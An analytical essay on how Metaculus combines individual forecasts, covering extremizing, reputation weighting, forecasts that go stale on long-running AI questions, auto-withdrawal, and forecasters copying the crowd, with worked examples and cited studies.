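The case for extremizing is weaker still when forecasts are public. Once people can see the Community Prediction, each forecast already contains some of the others' evidence, and extremizing counts that evidence again. Extremizing is even less necessary in prediction markets, because anyone who thinks the price is too cautious can make money by trading until the price is extreme enough.

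Supporters of extremizing replied that a factor of 1.5 also helped on the most recent 330 questions, and that a crowd's confidence probably changes slowly, so its recent record should be a fair guide to its next questions. One supporter put the chance that extremizing would help over the next 100 questions at about 70%, and the critic offered to bet against it. However, 1.5 was the second factor this supporter tried, after a larger one did slightly worse than no extremizing.

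In theory, a crowd whose members know different things should be somewhat underconfident, but the rolling test gives good reason to expect only a small gain on Metaculus.

### What the Metaculus Prediction weighted

For years Metaculus calculated an aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, that combined extremizing with giving more weight to forecasters with better track records. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes it as a model that calibrates and weights each user and is intended to beat even the best forecaster in the community.

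The exact formula was proprietary, but a Metaculus employee explained the weights in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. Every forecaster's reputation score started at −0.5. Each time a question resolved, the score changed according to how many points they had earned relative to others. Points depended on when people forecast and how accurate they were. Someone who joined a question late usually lost reputation, because there was little time left to earn points.

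Weighting and extremizing together can change a forecast a lot. If the two people at 10% on the dinner question have the best records, and each counts three times as much as anyone else, the weighted geometric mean of odds falls from 28% to 21%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 then lowers it to 9%. Only two of the nine people gave a forecast that low.

Keeping only the best forecasters is a simpler way to use past accuracy, but it almost always did worse than using the full crowd. The employee tested this by rebuilding the Community Prediction for each question from the 5 to 30 people with the highest reputation when the question opened. Groups of five did worse even than the aggregate of everyone else. Groups of 20 or more beat everyone else only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Removing the people with the lowest reputations also made the aggregate slightly worse, which surprised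 the employee.

Several things could explain this. A small group updates less often, so its forecasts go stale, and its members' errors are less likely to cancel out. Removing people with low reputations probably removed many newcomers, whose reputations start below zero, rather than bad forecasters. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave everyone some weight, beat nearly all the alternatives, though its lead may have been smaller on questions with many forecasters. These results depend on reputation being a good measure of accuracy, and a score that partly rewards early participation may not be.

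### Did it beat the median?

The post *a framework of prediction technologies* made a much stronger claim, that the Metaculus Prediction outperformed the community median by 24% on binary questions from 2015 to 2021 and by 9% on questions about numbers and dates. A reader who recalculated the scores found no way of dividing the data that gave 24%. The table gives that reader's Brier scores for binary questions and Metaculus's own figures for 2021.

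| Questions and scoring time | Metaculus Prediction | Community median |
|---|---|---|
| All, at resolution | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| All, averaged over each question's life | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| July 2018 onwards, at resolution | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| July 2018 onwards, averaged over each question's life | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.107 | 0.108 |

Over the whole period, the Metaculus Prediction was ahead by about 5%. From July 2018 it was slightly behind on binary questions but kept a lead of 3% to 5% on the log score for questions about numbers and dates. The starting date matters because Metaculus introduced the algorithm only in June 2017, so its forecasts for questions that resolved before then cannot have been made in advance.

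The 24% came from a different calculation, the "Metaculus postdiction", which calibrates each forecast with data from all the other questions, including those that resolved later. Its average log score on 885 binary questions was 0.519, 24% higher than the community's 0.419. No forecaster could have used this method at the time, because it depended on answers that nobody had yet.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so positive averages like these must come from a scale that Metaculus shifted. A different shift would change the 24% but not the gap of 0.1.

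A comment on *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives another comparison over all questions, with Brier scores of 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the Community Prediction. According to the comment, the gap was larger in some categories, including AI. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, but its old forecasts are still available in the site's Aggregation Explorer.

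### The two aggregates on AI questions

The 2023 analysis by three Metaculus staff members scored both aggregates on the AI questions that had resolved by then. The samples were small, so the scores describe past performance but are not a reliable guide to how the two methods would compare today.

| Resolved AI questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
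| 64 binary questions (Brier score) | 0.182 | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| 88 questions about numbers and dates (CRPS) | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction led by 0.025 on binary questions, several times its lead on questions in general. The simple Community Prediction was slightly better on numbers and dates. The gap was wider on the log score, where the Community Prediction scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842 (higher is better).

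A research scientist at Metaculus called the CRPS results roughly level and attributed the gap on the log score to the AI questions with the worst results, where the Community Prediction had been overconfident and extremizing made this worse. CRPS limits the penalty for a bad forecast, whereas the log score does not.

An overconfident forecast on a date question gives too narrow a range. One way to extremize a date forecast is to raise its probability curve to the power d and rescale it, which makes the curve narrower. Suppose a crowd's forecast for an AI milestone is a bell curve centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of four years. Setting d to 1.73 reduces the standard deviation to about three years. This improves the log score by 0.27 if the milestone arrives in 2030 but lowers it by 2.0 if it arrives in 2040. The narrower forecast scores better only if the milestone arrives within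 about three and a half years of 2030.

The same crowd may therefore have been too cautious about whether things would happen and too sure about when or how much, so making all its forecasts more confident can't correct both errors.

### What a gain from extremizing reveals about forecasters

Extremizing from 50% never moves an aggregate to the other side of 50%, so any improvement comes from stating the same calls more confidently. Suppose a crowd gives 60% to every event that goes on to happen and 40% to every event that doesn't. Its Brier score is 0.16, even though it has sorted the events perfectly. Extremizing by a factor of 5 turns 60% into 88% and lowers the Brier score to 0.014. If a second crowd also says 60%, but its events happen 60% of the time, its Brier score is 0.24, and any extremizing makes the score worse.

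If an extremizing factor fixed in advance improves the score, that is good evidence that the forecasts contained at least a little more information than their face values suggested. A factor chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a lucky run of outcomes can produce the same improvement.

Neither result shows that the individual forecasters were skilled. In the data from Baron and colleagues, the average forecast of the self-rated experts scored better than that of the other forecasters (0.187 against 0.196, where lower is better). After extremizing, the other forecasters scored better (0.139 against 0.148). Someone who saw only the extremized scores might hire the wrong group to make individual forecasts.

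The score of an extremized aggregate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast a site displays. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on AI questions, but visitors to the site see the Community Prediction, which has a different record. Readers can't get the better record simply by extremizing the displayed forecast. A factor of 1.73 would raise the 85% forecast of a US law on cybersecurity around AI models to 95%. That would be a mistake if all the forecasters had misread Congress in the same way, and the small underconfidence on Metaculus after 2020 gives little reason to extremize so much.

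## Old forecasts on questions that stay open for years

The rules in the last two sections all combine standing forecasts, and many of those are old on a question that stays open for years. A forecast can be sensible when someone enters it and badly wrong two years later, even if there has been no news.

### How an untouched forecast drifts

Suppose a forecaster enters 50% on a question about whether an AI system will reach some milestone within four years, and believes the chance is the same each year. That works out to about 16% a year, because the chance of four years without the event is then 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

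If two years pass and nothing happens, only two chances are left, and the right forecast is 1 − 0.84² = 29%. In general, a forecast of p should become

1 − (1 − p)^(time left / total time).

| Time passed without the event | Right forecast | Untouched forecast | Expected Brier penalty for not updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 year | 41% | 50% | 0.009 |
| 2 years | 29% | 50% | 0.043 |
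| 3 years | 16% | 50% | 0.116 |
| 3½ years | 8% | 50% | 0.174 |

The last column is the squared gap between the two forecasts, which is how much misstating a probability adds to the Brier score on average. This penalty grows slowly at first, so a forecaster who revisits a forecast after a year has lost little.

The chance of an AI milestone is rarely the same every year, though. If a run of strong results after two quiet years raises the yearly chance from 16% to 29%, the right forecast for the remaining two years is 50% again, so an unrevised forecast happens to be correct. If the yearly chance rises to 41%, the right forecast is 65%, and the unrevised one is too low. An old forecast on an AI question can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether progress has sped up enough to make up for the lost time.

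Date forecasts also become outdated. The previous section used a bell curve centered on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of four years. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, half of that curve covers dates that have already passed. Removing that half and doubling the rest moves the median to the autumn of 2032. A forecaster who doesn't make this update will have a log score 0.69 worse, whatever date turns out to be right.

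Old dates can also stay on display after a question has ended. Metaculus annulled a question about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, but the page still shows a median of August 2032 from 185 forecasters. The same page lists a similar question, about whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, which stood at 98%. Winning one tournament is easier than being better in general, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure how out of date the first one is. But a reader who takes August 2032 as the site's current view is relying on a forecast that nobody can update.

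### What drift does to the aggregate

Averaging many forecasts works well when people's errors are independent, because the errors cancel out. *Crowd Prediction Systems* explains that averaging helps less when errors are positively correlated. Errors from drift are strongly correlated, because as time passes, every forecast that isn't updated becomes wrong in the same direction.

Suppose 100 people enter 50% on the four-year question in its first week. Three years later, 40 of them return and lower their forecasts to 16%, while the other 60 leave theirs unchanged. The plain median is still 50% and the mean is 36%. The recency-weighted median is 16%, because the 40 newest forecasts have about 92% of the weight.

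Recency weighting can therefore correct for a lot of inactivity, and in this example 13 updates would have been enough. But if only ten people return, they hold 43% of the weight, and the Community Prediction stays at exactly 50%. A flat line on the chart could mean either that forecasters have reconsidered and still believe 50% or that most of them have left.

The effect on the time-averaged score depends on the outcome. If the milestone never arrives, an aggregate that stays at 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that follows the table averages 0.10. On Metaculus's Baseline score, the stale aggregate gets 0 and the updated one gets +50. If the milestone arrives at the end of the third year, the stale aggregate still gets 0, but the updated one gets −45 because its probability had been falling until the event. Before the outcome is known, the updated aggregate's expected score is about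 +13, compared with 0 for the stale one. A stale aggregate therefore does worse on average, but it can score better on a set of questions with a few surprising Yes answers.

Long-range forecasts may also be too high from the start. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that forecasters on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people log their own predictions, tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve Yes. The bias seemed to grow with the time left until resolution. A 50% forecast that should have been 40% on the first day will be even further off after three years in which nothing relevant happens.

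### Weighting by order or by age

Metaculus weights forecasts by the order in which they were made, regardless of their age. This hardly matters on a busy question, where the newest forecasts are usually a few days old. On a question that gets few forecasts, the newest may be a year old and still carry more weight than any other.

An alternative is to weight forecasts by age, for example by halving a forecast's weight every 60 days. Suppose a question has 20 forecasts that are all a year old, and one new person forecasts. Each old forecast has only 1.5% of the new one's weight, so the new forecast has 77% of the total weight and sets the median alone. Under Metaculus's weights, it would have 13%. Weighting by age is better here if something important happened during the year, but worse if nothing did, because one careless newcomer can then override 20 forecasts that were still reasonable.

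This kind of decay doesn't change the aggregate until a new forecaster arrives, because all the weights shrink by the same factor each day and everyone's share stays the same. If all the standing forecasts are 50%, no set of weights can produce an aggregate of 16%. An aggregator could instead apply the deadline formula to each old forecast, but this would require an assumption about how each forecaster expected the chance to change over time, and after a burst of AI news it would move the forecasts in the wrong direction.

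### Tests of decay

The best-known use of decay comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities, alone or in teams, and are ranked by their Brier scores. In both seasons of the tournament, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. The team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good past scores, and recalibrated the result.

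This doesn't show how much the decay contributed, because the researchers made all three adjustments together. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long questions, when there are few old forecasts to discount, so the other two adjustments or the teamwork probably explain much of that advantage.

Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, write the method as a formula. Each forecast p gets a decay weight d, which is larger for recent forecasts, and a skill weight w raised to a power γ, so that the aggregate is proportional to

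Σ d × w^γ × p.

They then extremize the result. They call the decay step "temporal subsetting", which suggests a rule that keeps a recent group of forecasts, much as Good Judgment Open's consensus line does, rather than one that discounts each forecast by its age in days.

Huang and colleagues tested versions of this method on 375 geopolitical questions with 2,240 human forecasters and three statistical models. The Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

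| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Decay only | 0.321 |
| Decay and extremizing | 0.319 |
| Decay, extremizing and skill weights | 0.304 |
| Neural network that learns the weights | 0.251 |

Skill weights helped more than extremizing, and the neural network, which sets each weight according to the question, the forecaster and the time, helped most. But every version of the older method included decay, so the table can't show whether decay helped. The setting was also very different from a long-range AI question. The median question was open for 42 days and the longest for 184. The project paid people $16 for two hours of work and invited them back every week to update their forecasts, so forecasts had less chance to go stale.

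### Weighting by shifts in opinion

Decay assumes that individual forecasts should become more accurate as an event gets closer and more information comes out, as Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) state in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*. That may be true on average, but it doesn't determine how quickly any particular forecast goes out of date. Kairosis, the method of Hassoun and colleagues, is designed to estimate that speed from the forecasts themselves.

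It starts by assuming a 10% chance that opinion shifts between one forecast and the next. It then compares earlier and later forecasts across five probability ranges, as described before, and weights each forecast by the probability that it was made after the latest shift.

In a small example, five people forecast about 50%, and then three forecast about 15%. With the settings that Hassoun and colleagues chose, this pattern is about six times as likely if the two groups come from separate distributions as if all eight forecasts come from one. If the last three people had also said about 50%, a single distribution would be about nine times as likely as two. In the first case, the method mostly discounts the five older forecasts. In the second, it discounts them mainly because it assumes from the start that old forecasts gradually lose value.

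In the earlier comparison on 650 Metaculus questions, Kairosis beat the plain median only slightly. Hassoun and colleagues also calculated, for each question, what share of the gap between the plain median's score and a perfect score each method closed. The Kairosis median closed 6% on average. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts averaged −14%, and exponential decay averaged −21%. These averages exaggerate the failures, because a slightly worse score counts for a lot on a question where the plain median was already almost perfect. Still, only the Kairosis median beat the plain median on all four versions of this measure, and the result didn't depend much on the exact settings.

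The method has two weaknesses on long AI questions. First, it can only follow the crowd's opinion. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which it tracked a change of opinion that turned out to be right, and four on which it tracked just as closely a change that turned out to be wrong, perhaps because forecasters had overreacted to news.

Second, Kairosis measures time in forecasts, not in days. A year without forecasts counts as no time at all, as it does in Metaculus's weights. The 650 questions were open for only 145 days on average, so they offer little evidence about questions that stay open for a decade with long gaps between forecasts. The exponential decay in the same test also measured time in forecasts. Neither study therefore tests a discount based on elapsed days, and the case for using one on long questions is still mostly theoretical.

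### Reminders and reaffirmed forecasts

No weighting rule can make up for a lack of new forecasts, so Metaculus has also tried to bring forecasters back. Metaculus' *New global notifications keep you current* describes alerts that go out when the Community Prediction shifts, when a set share of a question's open period has passed, or at regular intervals. The first kind doesn't help when the Community Prediction isn't moving, but the other two still go out because they depend only on the calendar.

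A forecaster who returns to a question and still agrees with their old forecast can reaffirm it, which enters the same forecast again with a new date. When Metaculus introduced the reaffirm button, it told users in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that reaffirming had no effect on their own scores but should make the aggregates more accurate.

Reaffirming helps only if people reconsider their forecasts before they click. Under a rule that discounts old forecasts, reaffirming a stale forecast does more damage than leaving it alone. On a group of related questions, one click reaffirms all of a person's forecasts. If 13 of the 100 people on the four-year question reaffirm 50% in the third year without noticing how little time is left, their forecasts become the newest, and the Community Prediction goes back to 50% even if 40 others had just lowered it to 16%.

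### Automatic withdrawal

Auto-withdrawal gives forecasters more reason to return to a question. Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a set period, which is 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user changes it, and emails a reminder first. Forecasters keep the score they earned before the withdrawal but earn nothing more until they return.

| Lifetime of the question | Default time before withdrawal |
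|---|---|
| 1 year | About 5 weeks |
| 4 years | About 5 months |
| 30 years | 3 years |

Metaculus's FAQ doesn't mention an upper limit. Without one, the default for the question about weakly general AI, which opened in 2020 and closes in 2200, would be about 18 years.

A window proportional to the question's length works well for deadline drift. If a forecaster on the four-year question enters the right forecast and doesn't update it before the withdrawal date, it is never more than 7 percentage points too high. The same limit holds for a 50% forecast on a thirty-year question, because the right forecast falls more slowly when more time is left.

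A default expiry window that grows with a question's length doesn't suit AI questions, because AI news arrives just as fast whether a question closes in four years or in thirty. A forecast made in August 2020 with a three-year window would have counted throughout the large swings in Metaculus's AGI date between then and April 2022. The default therefore keeps outdated forecasts in the aggregate for the most time on the longest questions, which include the best-known ones about AI.

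On 18 June 2025, Metaculus published *Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal*. The post drew 70 comments, more than any other on the site's *News* page between February and October of that year, so the feature evidently mattered to regular users.

The main drawback of auto-withdrawal is a smaller crowd. If individual forecasts on the four-year question also contain random errors of about 20 points, removing the 60 inactive people increases the random error of a plain mean from about 2 points to 3. Keeping them makes the mean 20 points too high, so removing them is clearly better. But if only four people were still active, the random error of their mean would be about 10 points, and removing forecasts that were just slightly out of date would make the aggregate worse.

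People who keep updating their forecasts may also differ from those who stop. Someone who returns every few months to a question about AI probably follows the field closely, which should make the forecast better informed. But enthusiasts may also make up a larger share of those who return, and auto-withdrawal doesn't filter forecasters by knowledge or enthusiasm.

Withdrawals can also change the aggregate a lot. If the five oldest of the nine forecasts on the robot dinner question expire, the remaining four are 30, 45, 60 and 70%, and the recency-weighted median rises from 45% to 60%.

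The withdrawal rule makes it harder to compare Metaculus's record over time. Withdrawals aren't retroactive, so the earlier part of a long question's chart includes forecasts their owners had long forgotten, while the later part includes only those that someone has recently confirmed. If the Community Prediction scores better on AI questions in 2026 than it did in 2023, forecasters may have improved, the questions may have been easier, or the site may have stopped counting people who had left. Anyone with the individual forecasts and their dates can test the last explanation by applying the withdrawal rule to the older questions and rescoring them.

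## Forecasters who copy the crowd

Reminders and auto-withdrawal bring people back to old questions, but returning forecasters see the Community Prediction on the same page as the slider. The quickest way to update is to enter that number. Copying it without new information of one's own is called herding, and most scoring systems reward herding.

### Why copying pays

The Community Prediction beats most forecasters, so Metaculus warns that a user could get decent scores by always copying it. Its advantage is partly arithmetic. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60% on the robot dinner question, and a third, who knows nothing about robots, enters the average, 40%.

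| Brier score | 20% forecast | 60% forecast | Average of the two scores | Copied 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| If No | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The copier beats the average score by 0.04 however the question resolves. That figure is the variance of the two forecasts. For any number of people, the mean forecast beats the average forecaster by the variance of the forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen use this fact in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) to show that when a platform scores people relative to one another, someone who knows nothing about a question should enter the crowd's average instead of leaving it blank. The proof doesn't strictly cover Metaculus, because the Community Prediction is a median and can do worse than the average forecaster on a single question.

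One of the two, who was then in Metaculus's top 50, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. They also found at least one person in the top ten whose forecasts had scored worse per question than the community's. The leaderboard at the time used Metaculus points, which mostly rewarded forecasting on many questions. Metaculus replaced the points in late 2023, but its Baseline leaderboard still favors people who forecast on everything, so copying the median still works there.

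### What prizes and leaderboards reward

Tournament prizes used to reward copying too, though less. Until March 2024, Metaculus scored each tournament forecast against the community median. It divided the prize money in proportion to e^(total score), multiplied by the fraction of the questions' lifetimes during which the person had an active forecast. A perfect copier's total score was 0, and e^0 is 1, so the copier got a small share. Most forecasters got less, because the median was hard to beat and their totals were negative.

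Metaculus now ranks tournament forecasters by their total Peer score and divides the money in proportion to the square of that total. It credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores. These scores help copiers because the median usually beats the average forecaster, so a copied forecast tends to earn a positive score instead of 0. But squaring works against copiers, since someone with three times a copier's total gets nine times the money.

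As a more direct fix, Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring anyone who skips a question as if they had entered the community median. Copying the median would then score no higher than skipping. Metaculus gives 0 for a skipped tournament question, so copying still has an advantage over skipping.

Other incentives push forecasters away from the crowd. If only the top three win prizes, a forecaster may do better with a bold guess that nobody else has made than with an honest one. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of the five. The incentive to distort a single question shrank a lot after about ten questions. Metaculus removes most of this problem by sharing the prize pool in proportion to squared scores,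 but it also gives medals to the top 5%, which brings back a threshold.

Unlike Metaculus, Good Judgment Open did not count zeros after a question resolved early, which gave forecasters a reason to start too high. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, a question stays open for a year, but the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and cannot happen after that. The best opening forecast is 74%. The site still seems to score this way, because its FAQ has been updated since their paper appeared and still describes the method.

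Scores can also discourage people from answering some questions at all. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact chance. This would keep good forecasters away from the most uncertain AI questions. Peer scores mostly fix this, because everyone on a question faces the same difficulty. But Metaculus acknowledges that its Peer leaderboard, which uses an average, may still discourage people from answering questions where they expect to gain less than usual.

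Metaculus has done less to discourage secrecy. A forecaster who explains a good argument helps competitors, and Sempere and Lawsen found that most of the top ten forecasters commented on fewer than one in six of the questions they forecast on. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organizers began requiring at least three comments from each participant after a quiet first round. Metaculus now gives medals for comments, but sharing an argument can still cost a forecaster prize money. Secrecy makes copying worse, because other people can see the crowd's number without learning how much evidence is behind it.

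### A crowd that is slow to move

Copying the Community Prediction doesn't move it at first, but makes it harder to move later. The nine forecasts on the dinner question had a recency-weighted median of 45%. Suppose four newcomers copy that figure, so that the four newest forecasts, with 57% of the total weight, are all copies. Then a leading robot company closes, and people who have heard the news start to forecast 15%.

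| New forecasts at 15% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction without the copiers | 45% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Community Prediction with the copiers | 45% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 15% |

One informed forecast is enough to start moving the aggregate without the copiers, but it takes three with them. Sempere and Lawsen call such aggregates "sticky" and add that people who copy to collect points with little effort also tend not to update often. Auto-withdrawal now limits how long a copied forecast counts if it isn't updated, but the default limit on a four-year question is still about five months.

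### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

Copying also makes a crowd look larger than it is. Suppose N people forecast and their errors are all of the same typical size, with variance σ². Suppose also that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the error in the plain mean is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

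For m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows that the crowd is worth

m = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,600 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,600 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the mean of 100 forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of three independent ones. If each person is typically wrong by 20 points, the mean of 100 independent forecasts is typically wrong by 2 points, but the mean of 100 correlated ones is wrong by 11. At a correlation of ρ, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, or about 3.3 here, so recruiting another 1,500 people would hardly help.

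Correlation also strengthens the case for recency weighting. If forecasters' errors are independent, Metaculus's weights reduce 1,600 forecasters to the equivalent of 154. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,600 are equivalent to only 3.33 independent forecasters, and the weights reduce that to 3.28, so favoring recent forecasts has almost no downside.

### Copying and innocent agreement

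The formula gives the same answer whatever causes the correlation. If forecasters can't see the Community Prediction but have all read the same chart of AI systems' scores on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, their forecasts will be similar even though nobody copied anyone. If the chart is misleading, they will be wrong in the same direction.

Hiding the Community Prediction prevents forecasters from copying it, but not from relying on the same chart. Copying, unlike shared reading, also loses whatever the copiers would have found out for themselves. If 20 people research a question and 80 others enter the mean of their forecasts, the mean of all 100 is the same as the mean of the 20. The loss is very small if the 80 would only have read the same chart, and large if some of them work with the AI systems the question is about.

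One way to distinguish copying from independent agreement is to look at when forecasts converge. Forecasts that agree while the Community Prediction is hidden can't have been copied from it. A cluster at exactly the displayed figure after the reveal suggests copying much more strongly. Metaculus staff have considered an accuracy measure that ignores forecasts close to the Community Prediction, but it would also penalize people who reached the same figure independently.

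Partial copying is harder to detect. Someone who believes 20%, sees a crowd forecast of 50% and enters 35% may be sensible, because the crowd probably knows things they don't. Entering 35% may still make the aggregate worse, because it counts the crowd's information twice and adds less of the forecaster's own. This double counting is also a reason not to extremize public forecasts.

### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

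Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing.

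When students could see each other's answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on that range was more likely to be misled.

The individual students did get better on average by looking at the others, though, while the group barely improved. Collective error equals the average individual error minus the spread, which is also why copying helps the copier. If the spread shrinks and the collective error hardly changes, the average individual error must have fallen.

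*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that a group's mean guess became more accurate when members could see how others had guessed on average. In 13 trials, 40 people guessed quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person saw only the average guess of four others and could revise twice. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. In control groups, where people revised alone, it hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68).

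The group improved because people further from the truth tended to revise more, even after allowing for how far their estimates were from their neighbors'. The average therefore moved towards the people who were right to begin with.

In other trials, Becker and colleagues connected everyone to a single central person. When that person's guess was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A platform that shows its aggregate too early risks giving the first few forecasters the same influence.

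*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four datasets with 2,885 people, likewise found that the effect depends on the initial estimates and on how centralized the network is.

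### Experiments on real forecasts

The Good Judgment Project ran a test with event forecasts instead of calorie guesses. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. The table gives first-year Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale for people without training in probability.

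| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and working in a team helped much more. Team members shared news and criticized each other's reasoning, and those who commented more were more accurate. Their website did not systematically display teammates' forecasts, so they had fewer numbers to copy. The teams also received extra training in teamwork, which may explain part of their lead.

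These scores are for individuals, and what makes individuals more accurate can make the aggregate less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) found this on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Across 2,147 earnings announcements, users who looked at the current forecasts before entering their own were more accurate but relied less on what they knew themselves. The site's consensus was less accurate when more users looked.

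People with little to contribute may be more likely to look at existing forecasts, so Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize. They hid those forecasts from randomly chosen users, took a blind forecast, and then showed them the others' forecasts and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the revised ones on 10, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. After the pilot, in November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users until they had made a forecast, and the consensus became more accurate over the following year. This is the best evidence that displaying an aggregate can make it less accurate, because the forecasters, incentives and outcomes were all real.

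Earlier mistakes lasted longer when people could see them. Some users influenced later forecasts much more than others did, but were no more accurate.

### What Metaculus does about copying

Metaculus's main defense against copying is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days, though it can be weeks on some tournament questions. Three days is 0.2% of the life of a four-year question. After that, forecasters can see the crowd's number before they make or update their own forecasts. Users can choose to keep the Community Prediction hidden from themselves, but those most inclined to copy it have the least reason to hide it.

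Some questions also give the hidden period extra weight in coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a person has a forecast standing. If the hidden period counts for 50% of coverage, anyone who waits for the reveal can reach at most 50%. This encourages people to make an early forecast of their own, but they can still switch to copying on the fourth day. At a weight of 100%, keeping a forecast up for the next four years would add nothing to their coverage. The tournament formula introduced in March 2024 has no separate coverage term, so the weight probably matters less than it used to.

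Spot scores do more to prevent copying, because Metaculus normally takes them at the moment it reveals the Community Prediction, before forecasters can copy it. They are a good test of judgment, but on a long AI question they only cover the first few days. Someone who forecast well when a question opened in January 2027 and ignored every later development would still have a good spot score.

Metaculus says it averages most scores over time because it wants forecasts to stay up to date for readers. It has considered scoring forecasts 10% of the way through a question's life, or about five months into a four-year question. Forecasters would have had time to do research by then, but they could also see the Community Prediction. None of these scores rewards both independent forecasts and regular updates, and a long question needs both.

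Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default, which also guards against copying. A bot can copy the Community Prediction onto every question with almost no effort, and many bots built on the same language model would probably make similar mistakes. Sempere and Lawsen describe another risk, that someone could improve their relative score by creating puppet accounts that forecast badly. Excluding bots doesn't stop people from asking the same chatbot and entering its answer themselves. If 100 people do that, the site will count them as 100 human forecasters, though their errors may be as correlated as those of 100 bots.

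If Metaculus adopted Estimize's solution and hid the Community Prediction from each person until they had entered a forecast, even someone who joined a long question in its third year would have to make their first forecast without seeing it. This would not help with updates, because a returning forecaster has already seen the number.

### Measuring herding on AI questions

None of these experiments used AI questions, so they don't show how much herding there is in Metaculus's AI forecasts. The Estimize result is the closest comparison, but companies report earnings every quarter, which regularly gives forecasters evidence of whether to trust their own judgment. Someone forecasting general AI may wait decades for that evidence, and may reasonably rely on the crowd more. But an ordinary Metaculus user may have less private information about AI than an Estimize user has about their own employer's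 sales, in which case copying the crowd would lose less information.

The spread of forecasts is also a poor guide. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by decades, but they could all be too early or too late for the same reason.

Metaculus could measure herding directly by hiding the Community Prediction from a random half of the newcomers to a long-running AI question and comparing their first forecasts with those of the other half. It already has the data for a rougher test: how far people who forecast before the Community Prediction was revealed moved towards it afterwards. Either test would show within weeks how strongly the Community Prediction influences forecasters, but Metaculus wouldn't know whether it makes their forecasts more accurate until the questions resolve.

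## Questions with few forecasters

Copying makes a large crowd behave like a small one. Many AI questions have few forecasters to begin with, and Metaculus computes the Community Prediction the same way for three forecasters as for 1,900.

### What extra forecasters add

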